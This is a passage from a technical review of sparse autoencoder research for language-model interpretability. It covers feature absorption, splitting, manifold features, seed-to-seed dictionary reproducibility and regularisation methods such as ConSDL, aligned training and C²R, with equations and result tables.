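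Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data with four known features, represented by perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently.

The researchers then made one of the rare features appear only when the common feature did, without changing how often the rare feature appeared. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still perfectly recovered the other two features, which were independent. The SAE had as many latents as there were features, so a shortage of latents cannot explain the result.

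In another test, the size of the parent feature varied slightly, and absorption became partial:

| Parent's true size | Child's true size | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers fit a child latent that always supplies about 0.78 of the parent feature, since $\sqrt{1^2+0.78^2} \approx 1.27$. The parent latent supplies the rest and shuts off when the parent feature is smaller than 0.78. Weaker absorption remained even when the parent feature was absent from 5% of the child's appearances.

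Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the L1 penalty for a parent and child feature of equal size. In their proof, the absorbing latent's direction grows longer as it takes over the parent, so full absorption reduces the penalty by 1 on each sample where both features occur. If all directions must have length 1, absorption still lowers the penalty, but only by 0.59.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) makes a more general argument about which dictionaries can be a minimum of the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, whatever the data. One necessary condition rules out a latent that fires only when another does, unless both have the same direction. "Short" therefore can't have its own direction if it never fires without "starts with S". Mutually exclusive categories satisfy the condition easily when their directions are perpendicular, and absorption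 turns a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, such as "short" and "starts with S but isn't short". The theory assumes that the encoder finds the best possible code for every activation, which a real SAE may not do. However, real SAEs met the theory's conditions on their own training data and increasingly violated them on data less like it.

A smaller dictionary or a stronger penalty causes a different problem. As the survey explains, a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features can reduce its error by merging correlated features into one latent, which researchers call hedging. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when a shared parent direction, such as "fruit", becomes a cheaper code than separate directions for apple, banana and pear. For $k$ active children, each with a distinctive part of size $s$, the threshold for the sparsity weight is

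$$\lambda_c=\frac{s^2k}{k-1}.$$

Leaving out the distinctive parts adds $s^2k$ to the squared error, and using one latent instead of $k$ removes $k-1$ active latents. With three children and $s=0.5$, the threshold is $s^2k/(k-1)=0.375$. *HiPACE* also calls this outcome absorption, although here the general direction replaces the specific ones, the reverse of the "short" example.

### Features spread over a curve

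Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider features that occupy a curved region of several dimensions, called a manifold, instead of the single directions discussed so far. When they trained SAEs on points spread around a circle, additional latents divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents.

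The geometry explains these small gains. To reconstruct a point on the circle halfway between two neighbouring latents, both must fire, and their total activation is 1 divided by the cosine of half the angle between them. This total is 1.41 with 4 evenly spaced latents, 1.08 with 8, and 1.01 with 24. Each extra latent slightly reduces the total activation needed to reconstruct some points, and no latent corresponds to the circle as a whole.

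This could prevent a large dictionary from finding rare features. The average loss weights each feature by how often it occurs, so a slight improvement on a common feature can be worth more than the first latent for a rare one. Michaud and colleagues suppose that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, and that the loss on a feature with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-b}$. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the number of features that the dictionary finds grows in proportion to its size $N$. If $b$ is smaller, that number grows only as

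$$N^{(1+b)/(1+a)}.$$

With $a=0.5$ and $b=0.2$, for example, a dictionary ten times larger learns about 6.3 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned 3 million features, and about 97 million latents represented the curved one.

It is unknown whether this happens in real SAEs. Michaud and colleagues do not know the true frequencies of features in language models or the shapes of curved ones, and their theory leaves out absorption by assuming that each latent serves a single feature. The outcome depends heavily on shape. When the points in their toy data also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped dividing the region and the loss levelled off early. If features in real networks vary this way, curved features may do little harm.

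### The case for specific latents

Chanin and colleagues write that feature splitting is "not necessarily problematic", because a user may prefer separate latents for capital and lowercase L to a single latent for both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, says that finer features can be beneficial or less useful. Its example of a less useful feature is a latent that fires on the word "bank" regardless of meaning.

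Jin and colleagues reply that splitting hides the broad concept that the model actually uses, and that it spends latents on variants of known concepts when they could have represented new ones. The second objection is easier to support, because the first assumes that the model uses mathematics as a single unit. Dorrell's result makes that assumption hard to judge from a dictionary. In one well-known case, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split in larger dictionaries into latents for its digits, its letters and its ASCII characters. Dorrell argues that this split is not evidence against a hierarchy inside the network, since dictionary learning would split a hierarchy anyway. By the same reasoning, it is not evidence for three separate concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* suggests a causal test of whether split latents have distinct roles. If changing the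 algebra latent affected the model's behaviour differently from changing the geometry latent, the finer description would be better supported.

Absorption is harder to defend because users cannot guess a latent's exceptions, even if a description such as "starts with S, except in 'short'" is accurate. *SAEBench* gives the example of a latent that fires on 95% of words starting with S and fails on an arbitrary 5%. Missing "short" does no harm, but Chanin and colleagues point out that people may want to use latents to track bias or deceptive behaviour, where a latent that fails to fire could give false reassurance.

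*Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that a linear probe can expose such gaps by responding strongly where the latent is inactive and another latent points in a similar direction. But the probe needs labelled examples of the concept, and anyone who has those could use the probe itself to detect the concept. For unlabelled concepts, Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for a mismatch between encoder and decoder. In their toy data, the parent latent's encoder responded negatively to the child, while its decoder direction stayed unchanged. They caution that such a mismatch may have causes other than absorption.

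## Dictionaries that differ between training runs

If a language model used a definite set of features and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) found them, every training run on the same activations would produce the same dictionary. Researchers test this by training an SAE twice, changing only the random seed. The two dictionaries overlap but are rarely identical, and published figures for the overlap range from under a third to more than nine tenths.

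### Matching two dictionaries

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so the twelfth latent of one run may correspond to the nine-thousandth of another. To compare two runs, researchers first pair their latents, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and about 0.7 for directions 45 degrees apart. In 512 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.035, so 0.7 is far above chance.

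The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A faster method takes each latent's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several latents share a neighbour. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found almost the same overlap with either method.

The way of summarising the pairs matters more. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both lead to the same partner, with both cosines at least 0.7. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, instead average over all pairs. Their score, PW-MCC, is

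$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\text{pairings}}\sum_{(i,j)}\frac{|\langle a_i,b_j\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the decoder directions of the two runs and $n$ is the number of latents in each. If half the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and half 0.65, the mean would be 0.80 and half the pairs would pass a threshold of 0.7. If every pair had a cosine of 0.80, the mean would be the same and all of them would pass.

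### 30% shared or a mean of 0.80

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that two SAEs trained from different seeds shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Training more SAEs slowly turned up more counterparts, but after nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still appeared in no other.

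Some of these orphans were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically generated description of it scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it fired. Its assigned partner in the other run had an alignment of only 0.10 with it and fired on short fragments inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss latents that people would find meaningful.

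Song and colleagues reached a mean cosine of about 0.80 with TopK SAEs, but much of the gap between this and Paulo and Belrose's result comes from the metric. In one pair of Song and colleagues' runs, 13,640 of 16,383 matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Together with a mean of 0.80, this implies that between 48% and 83% of the pairs were above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's condition on the encoder would lower the share further, possibly by a lot. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found that 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7 but only 1.7% also met the encoder condition.

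Dictionary size explains part of the remaining difference. Song and colleagues used 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, while Paulo and Belrose used twice as many on that model and eight times as many on Llama. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches across seeds for 91.8% of latents in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768, though the largest also had twice as many active latents per input. Paulo and Belrose varied dictionary size and the number of active latents separately, and found that overlap fell as either increased and rose with longer training.

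Neither metric nor size explains why the two groups rank the architectures differently. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than ReLU with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity, while Song and colleagues found it more stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, side with Paulo and Belrose. They estimate the chance that a latent reappears in another run, with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, and call it stable if the chance is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. Their results for GPT-2 with 16,384 latents include these:

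| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 dictionaries are more consistent between training runs but reconstruct less. Rarely active latents may explain why Song and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues found opposite rankings. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries had many such latents, whose poor matches lowered the mean, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss that revives inactive latents. Matches also varied with frequency within Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, where the average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent.

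### What changes between runs

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Most latents appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and few fell in between. The unstable latents fired less often and tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them did little damage to reconstruction or next-token prediction. Removing stable latents had a much larger effect on both, even when the comparison removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency.

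Although the individual directions changed from run to run, together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues explain this with a synthetic dictionary in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run, because each run divided the plane differently.

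This mechanism probably operates in GPT-2 as well, but less cleanly. The unstable latents there have an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, out of 768. The region they share is therefore a large part of the space, so its recurrence is much less informative than that of a plane. More training did not remove the problem, since the unstable fraction levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

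In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. Across whole dictionaries, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation, so the two studies are compatible. The highest-ranked latents, which researchers usually look at first, were an exception. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, a worse result than for latents picked at random.

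The cause is a small number of enormous values, called massive activations, at a few positions in a text. Because of them, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied lies along a single direction. One latent pointing along that direction could represent it, but so could two latents tilted 60 degrees to either side. If each is active at size 1, their sideways parts cancel and their forward parts of 0.5 add up to 1. Both solutions reconstruct the direction exactly, and TopK has no term that favors one over the other as long as both fit within its $k$ latents. Training runs with different seeds therefore represent the direction with different sets of latents. Removing one of the tilted pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which is why such latents look so important.

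An L1 penalty separates the two solutions, because the activations add up to 2 in one and 1 in the other. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 latents rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. In Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, a similar penalty raised sharing from 11% to 98%. A per-example term was enough in both cases because the original loss was almost the same for the different solutions.

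Removing the dominant direction before training, and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards, also worked. In the affected models, sharing among the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But sharing across whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain the most obvious failures but not most of the instability.

### Matching directions and matching behaviour

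Two latents can have the same direction but activate on different inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that similarity of direction does not constrain similarity of activation, or vice versa, even when both dictionaries reconstruct everything exactly. They propose replacing one-to-one matching with optimal transport, which can divide a latent among several counterparts. Suppose one run has a single latent and another splits it into two with the same direction, one carrying 70% of its squared activation and the other 30%. In the simplest case, transport assigns 70% of the original to the first and 30% to the second, while one-to-one matching has to leave one of them out.

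*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched latents have the same effect. In two image models, Li removed a latent's contribution from every part of an image, did the same for its match from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained with another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

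A simpler calculation at the layer itself predicted nearly all these outcomes. It gives the relative error as

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of their activations across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. The smallest possible value is $1-(c\rho)^2$, so a pair can stay within a quarter only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two latents with a direction cosine of 0.7 miss this limit even if they fire on exactly the same inputs. The usual threshold is therefore too loose for anyone who wants to replace one latent with its match.

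Even if every run learned the same dictionary, different latents could fire on the same input. With directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the activation $(2,1)$ equals 2 times the first plus 1 times the second, and also 1 times the first plus $\sqrt2$ times the third. Both codes are exact and use two latents. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that dictionaries with this kind of ambiguity exist in general, and measure its effect on Pythia-160M. Two TopK runs had an average direction cosine of 0.81, close to Song and colleagues' result, but on a typical input, the latents active in both runs made up only 40% of those active in either.

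### Conditions for a unique solution

A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it, apart from the order and scale of its latents. Song and colleagues adapt a classic theorem about when this holds. The theorem requires different codes with at most $k$ active latents to produce different activations, a condition the example above violates. If two dictionaries meet this condition and exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of codes, they must be the same.

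The set in the theorem contains $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ codes for $n$ latents, which is 940,800 for 16 latents and $k=3$. Song and colleagues ran a synthetic test with the same number of latents and the same $k$ but only 50,000 samples. The TopK directions still had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true ones, so the theorem's set is larger than necessary. For 16,384 latents, even $k=3$ would require more than $10^{24}$ codes. The theorem shows that sparsity can make a dictionary unique in principle, but it does not guarantee that real SAEs will agree.

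The number of latents also has to suit the data. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features, it recovered the features well, with a score of 0.95, but two runs agreed at only 0.77 because they used their spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 features, the recovery score was 0.75 and the agreement score was 0.60. One dictionary can have both problems, with more latents than it needs for common topics and too few for rare ones.

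Nelson and colleagues give conditions that allow for small errors. One is that the dictionary roughly preserves the length of codes:

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2\le\|Dz\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|z\|^2.$$

This has to hold for every code $z$ built from the latents that are active on either of two randomly chosen inputs. Near-duplicate directions break it, because activating one at 1 and the other at $-1$ gives a code of squared length 2 and an output close to zero. The other conditions are low reconstruction error, activations that vary enough in size, and latents that occur in sufficiently different combinations. The last condition rules out a child latent that never fires without its parent, a situation that also leads to absorption.

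### The one-pass encoder

These theorems assume that the encoder finds good codes. Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for each input, whereas a standard SAE computes its code with one matrix multiplication and a simple cut-off, which is called amortised inference. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as giving up some precision for speed. Training fits the dictionary to the codes, so the encoder's errors affect the dictionary too. Choi and colleagues suspect that these errors push different runs towards different dictionaries.

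Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no learned encoder. For each activation, it holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the non-negative code that minimises half the squared reconstruction error plus the usual L1 penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. The search takes repeated small steps, each of which improves the reconstruction, shrinks the code slightly and sets any negative values to zero. A second search then adjusts the sizes of the active latents without the L1 penalty. For a single latent with a true size of 1 and $\lambda=0.1$, the first search gives 0.9 and the second restores it to 1. The method then holds the codes fixed and updates the dictionary to reduce the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty on very similar directions that are active on the same sample. The objective couples samples only through a count that normalises this second penalty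 over the batch, whereas *C²R* couples them through its batch penalty.

Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE on two image models and two small language models. ConSDL's average cosine similarity between runs was 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of the six SAEs but only 1.9% above the best. The average correlation between the activations of matched latents was 0.78, which is 35.9% above the average and 13.3% above the best, so the gain is clearer in how consistently latents fire across runs.

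Experiments on synthetic data show that the encoder makes errors. Choi and colleagues took trained ReLU dictionaries and replaced only the codes with fully optimised ones. The correlation with the true activations rose from 0.83 to 0.98 with about 3,000 latents, but only from 0.16 to 0.17 with about 12,000, where the dictionary itself was poor. Because better codes cannot fix a poor dictionary after training, ConSDL uses optimised codes throughout training.

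Other results suggest that the encoder is not the only cause. Nelson and colleagues tried an encoder that refines its code in five steps. On synthetic data, different runs then learned almost identical dictionaries. On Pythia-160M, the encoder lowered the reconstruction error but also lowered the average cosine between runs from 0.86 to 0.80. Agreement also fell on an image model. They attribute this drop in agreement to optimisation difficulties. Paulo and Belrose give a related explanation for instability in general, which is that the SAE loss has many local minima and different starting weights lead to different ones.

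In ConSDL, precise codes help only in combination with other changes. With only the first search, the average cosine on Pythia-160M was 0.29, and 9,767 of 12,288 latents never fired. Adding the second search raised the cosine to 0.84 but left 3,191 near-duplicates, which can inflate a matching score. The full method removed the duplicates and scored 0.81. A different encoder may therefore not be the only way to get the same benefit.

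ConSDL dictionaries agreed more between runs, but their latents still split as the dictionary grew. One latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, for features such as fur, tails and puppies, while ReLU and TopK SAEs kept a single broad latent. ConSDL takes more computation than an ordinary SAE, and Choi and colleagues did not test it on models with billions of parameters.

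### Cheaper ways to make runs agree

Jedryszek and Crook keep the encoder and add a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, the fraction of active latents shared across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 at $k=40$. The number of shared latents therefore grew much less than the fraction did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mainly by making the dictionary smaller, but they did not train an unpenalised SAE of that size to check.

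Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, instead constrain how each latent's encoder and decoder directions relate. If a single latent with encoder direction $w_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and decoder direction $w_{\mathrm{dec}}$ reconstructs an activation perfectly, without biases, then

$$x=(w_{\mathrm{enc}}\cdot x)\,w_{\mathrm{dec}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_{\mathrm{enc}}\cdot w_{\mathrm{dec}}=1.$$

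In ordinary SAEs, the product of a latent's encoder and decoder vectors is close to 1 for many latents, but it is near zero for a second group that tends to be hard to interpret. Aligned training fixes the product at 1 for every latent by adding the right multiple of the decoder direction to a freely trained vector. It needs no extra loss term or setting to tune. On Gemma 2 2B with 65,000 latents, the two runs' dictionaries were more similar throughout training than those of standard SAEs, and almost no latents were dead. Reconstruction also improved, whereas forcing the encoder and decoder directions to be identical made it worse. The tests covered only two small language models.

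Starting every run from the same point also produces agreement, which can make a method look more stable than it is. Archetypal SAEs, which keep dictionary directions within the range of the data, had a reputation for stability that *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) traces to their shared starting directions. It reports that on an image model, an ordinary TopK SAE with this start had an average distance of 0.068 between matched latents, against 0.433 with random starts and 0.243 for the full archetypal method. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope that every SAE in that collection used the same seed, so matches between its dictionaries may partly reflect the common start.

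Gerasimov and colleagues build a more reproducible dictionary by pooling the latents of several independently trained SAEs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the latents most likely to reappear in other runs, and briefly training the result. The new dictionary contains few unstable latents and explains nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Some of its latents drift towards less reproducible directions during the brief training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction even though different runs don't learn the same ones.

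## Penalties computed across a batch of activations

Jin and colleagues attribute feature splitting and absorption to objectives that treat each activation separately. Their method, C²R (cross-sample consistency regularisation), presented at ICML 2026, adds a penalty that depends on how a latent behaves across a whole batch. C²R reduces absorption, but so do two rival methods whose added terms don't compare examples, and one of them reduces it more than C²R does.

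### How C²R scores a batch

Write $Z_i$ for the list of values that latent $i$ takes on a batch, one for each activation. The length of this list, $\|Z_i\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of its squares. For each latent $i$, C²R finds the latent $j(i)$ with the most similar decoder direction, adds the two lengths, and multiplies the sum by the squared cosine $c_i^2$ between the two directions:

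$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|_2+\|Z_{j(i)}\|_2\big).$$

Here $m$ is the number of latents, and a negative cosine counts as zero. The training loss is the usual loss plus a constant times this penalty.

The loss couples the examples in a batch because it depends on $\|Z_i\|_2$, the length of the vector of a latent's activations across the batch. The derivative of this length with respect to one activation $z$ is $z/\|Z_i\|_2$, which shrinks as the latent becomes more active on other examples. With an L1 penalty, the derivative is the same for every active latent. Under C²R, adding an activation to a latent that is often active increases the penalty less than adding it to one that rarely fires, which favours keeping a concept on one latent.

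Suppose a concept occurs at size 1 in 100 activations. If a single latent represents it, that latent's length (the L2 norm of its values across the batch) is 10. If two latents with the same direction each cover 50 of the activations, each has a length of 7.07, for a total of 14.14. The L1 penalty is 100 in both cases, so only a penalty on the total length favors the single latent.

Absorption is less simple. In the earlier toy data, 80 activations contain only a parent feature of size 1, and another 20 contain the parent and a child feature of size 0.5. The child's latent can take over none, some or all of the parent on those 20:

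| | Separate latents | 20% absorbed | Fully absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length for the parent latent | 10.00 | 9.63 | 8.94 |
| Length for the child latent | 2.24 | 2.41 | 5.00 |
| Sum of lengths | 12.24 | 12.04 | 13.94 |
| Squared cosine | 0 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 1.66 | 11.16 |

Without the cosine weight, the sum is higher for full absorption than for separate latents, whereas the L1 penalty is lower for full absorption. But the sum is lowest at 20% absorption.

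To see why, let the child's latent take over a small fraction $\alpha$ of the parent. The parent's length falls by about $2\alpha$. The child's length rises by only about $4.5\alpha^2$, because the absorbed part combines with the child like the sides of a right-angled triangle. A little absorption therefore always lowers the unweighted sum. In general, the sum is

$$\sqrt{A+(1-\alpha)^2C}+\sqrt{B+\alpha^2C},$$

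where $A$ adds up the parent's squared sizes where it occurs alone, $C$ does the same where the child is also present, and $B$ adds up the child's squared sizes. The minimum is at

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{\sqrt{A/B}+1}.$$

With $A=80$ and $B=5$, this is 0.2. In the paper's main text, the $+1$ is inside the square root, which would give 0.24, but the appendix derivation leads to the formula above.

Jin and colleagues' guarantee applies above this threshold, where any further absorption raises the sum. They checked 4,555 pairs of latents with absorption in trained SAEs and found that 88.1% were above it. The rest had little absorption, and for them penalizing the unweighted sum encourages more. The median ratio $A/B$ was 81.56, which puts the threshold at about 0.10. For a typical pair, the guarantee therefore covers reducing absorption only to about that level, and penalizing the lengths alone would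 not remove it entirely.

### What the similarity weight changes

The squared cosine exempts unrelated latents, since perpendicular directions have a cosine of zero. It also makes turning two similar directions apart a second way to lower the penalty. On the toy data, the squared cosine moves the minimum from 20% absorption to none, because the separate latents are perpendicular and incur no penalty.

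In this example, most of the increase in the penalty comes from the weight. When half the parent has moved to the child's latent, the penalty rises at a rate of 13.4 per unit of $\alpha$. The growing similarity of the directions, which acts through the weight, contributes 12.4 of this, and the growing lengths contribute 1.0. At full absorption the two contributions are closer, at 4.5 and 3.2.

The unweighted sum of lengths is lower for some kinds of splitting, and only the weight corrects this. In the earlier example of 50 activations about algebra and 50 about geometry, splitting mathematics into two latents, each combined with one topic, gives a total length of 15.8, compared with 17.1 for one mathematics latent and two topic latents. The weighted penalty is higher for the split because the two combined directions have a cosine of 0.8, while the three separate ones are perpendicular.

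The formula in *C²R* adds two lengths, so it penalises similar latents even if they never fire together, although the abstract describes the method as penalising their co-activation. A penalty on co-activation alone would miss fully absorbed parents, because the parent's latent never fires when the child's does.

### Results on language models

Jin and colleagues mainly compared their method with OrtSAE (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025), which discourages similar decoder directions with a penalty that does not depend on activations. They also tested Matryoshka SAEs. All three methods started from BatchTopK and used the Gemma-2-2B setup described earlier, with 500 million training tokens and about 100 active latents per activation.

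The table gives averages over five seeds, with 95% confidence intervals for absorption. The KL score compares the language model's predictions before and after the reconstruction replaces the original activation. It is 1 if the predictions do not change and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than a vector of zeros.

| | Absorption rate | KL score | Average cosine with nearest latent |
|---|---|---|---|
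| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.9621 | 0.333 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.9615 | 0.104 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.9628 | 0.099 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.9597 | 0.187 |

C²R cut absorption by about two thirds without hurting reconstruction. But OrtSAE achieved 87% of that reduction, and their confidence intervals overlap. This fits the toy calculation, where most of the pressure came from the directions.

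In single runs on other models, layers and training data, C²R always had less absorption than OrtSAE, sometimes by a wide margin. On Llama-3-8B, for example, the rates were 0.041 for C²R and 0.098 for OrtSAE. The batch lengths may therefore contribute to the difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because Jin and colleagues tried five strengths for C²R and report no similar search for OrtSAE. When they added C²R to an OrtSAE dictionary, absorption fell only from 0.061 to 0.052.

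The paper's text also states that C²R had the lowest absorption on Llama-3-8B, although its results list 0.035 for Matryoshka. On Qwen3-8B, C²R had the lowest rate, 0.0018, but the baseline was already at 0.0074, so there was little absorption to reduce. The KL score fell slightly, from 0.9889 to 0.9874. Splitting did not change, as all four methods used an average of 1.115 latents per first letter, or 29 latents for 26 letters. Even on Gemma-2-2B, splitting only fell from 28.5 latents to 27, with overlapping intervals. The first-letter test therefore provides little evidence about whether C²R prevents splitting.

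Better evidence of practical value comes from a test in which researchers remove a misleading cue, such as gender in a profession classifier, by setting a few latents to zero. C²R scored 0.105 on this test, compared with 0.035 for BatchTopK, 0.086 for OrtSAE and 0.117 for Matryoshka.

### Merging distinct features

A penalty that favors using frequently active latents can also merge unrelated concepts. Suppose two unrelated features each occur at size 1 in 100 different activations. If each feature has its own latent, the lengths of the two latents' values across the batch add up to 20. A single latent pointing halfway between the features, with a value of 0.71 on all 200 activations, has a length of 10, but it loses half of each activation's squared size.

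Jin and colleagues found this kind of damage when they made the penalty less selective. Removing the cosine weight lowered the KL score from 0.963 to 0.844 and raised the average cosine between neighbouring latents from 0.10 to 0.43. Keeping the weight but applying the penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours gave a KL score of 0.944 and an average cosine of 0.57. Both variants had less absorption than the full method, so a low absorption rate alone does not show that a dictionary is good.

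The damage did not show up in automatic interpretability scores either, which measure how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a short description. The variant without the cosine weight scored highest, at 0.987, compared with 0.924 for the full method.

Even with the weight, the penalty's strength has to be tuned. Doubling the strength from its chosen value lowered absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 but lowered the KL score from 0.963 to 0.952. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress legitimate distinctions between features with moderately similar directions. OrtSAE has the same risk because it also assumes that similar directions mean redundant latents.

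### Rare features and the cost of the search

Each batch held 2,048 activations, so a feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens is absent from most batches and rarely appears twice in one. If a parent feature appears only once in a batch, and its child appears with it, each latent's length is the size of one activation. The sum of lengths then equals the L1 penalty and favours full absorption. The cosine weight still discourages absorption, but in proportion to the lengths, so its effect is weak for rare features.

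Jin and colleagues see this weakness as an advantage, because a strong push could drive a developing latent away from a useful direction. In their tests, 0.9% of C²R's latents never fired, compared with 4.6% of OrtSAE's and 0.06% of BatchTopK's. They also checked whether rare features are absorbed more. If anything, more common first letters tended to have higher absorption rates, with a rank correlation of 0.40. But they ran this check on a BatchTopK dictionary, so it does not show how well C²R protects rare features.

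Finding every latent's nearest neighbour requires a table of cosines that grows with the square of the dictionary size, reaching about 4.3 billion entries for 65,536 latents. Jin and colleagues borrow two shortcuts from OrtSAE. They divide the latents at random into eight chunks of 8,192 and search only within each chunk, which reduces the number of cosines to an eighth. They also apply the penalty only at every fifth training step, with five times the weight.

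Together, the shortcuts cut the computation to one fortieth. Any two latents share a chunk in about one search out of eight, which still amounts to about 6,000 times over roughly 244,000 training steps. Korznikov and colleagues found that OrtSAE took 4% to 11% longer to train than BatchTopK, depending on the chunk size, and Jin and colleagues reported a slightly higher overhead for C²R.

### Repairs that work differently

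*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces a method designed to improve reconstruction, not to prevent splitting or absorption. During training, the method keeps the $nk$ largest latent values across a batch of $n$ activations and sets the rest to zero. Whether a latent fires on one token can therefore depend on which other tokens are in the batch. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so the SAE processes each activation separately. In the paper's experiments, some activations used a single latent and others used more than 80. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

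This shared budget leaves the incentive for absorption in place, because using one latent instead of two frees a slot for any activation in the batch. Measured effects are mixed. In Jin and colleagues' tests on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK had less absorption than TopK (0.20 against 0.27). In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found more absorption with BatchTopK than with TopK on GPT-2 (0.19 against 0.11).

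OrtSAE penalizes the mean squared cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the same chunk. This penalty depends only on the decoder weights, so it does not vary with the batch. On the toy data it is 0 for separate latents and 0.8 for full absorption, so it opposes absorption without comparing samples. Korznikov and colleagues describe a BatchTopK latent that fires only on the word "Queen". Its direction is close to a combination of two OrtSAE latents, one for the same word and one for royal titles. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE reduced absorption from 0.220 to 0.095 and explained 83.6% of the variance, against 84.3% for BatchTopK.

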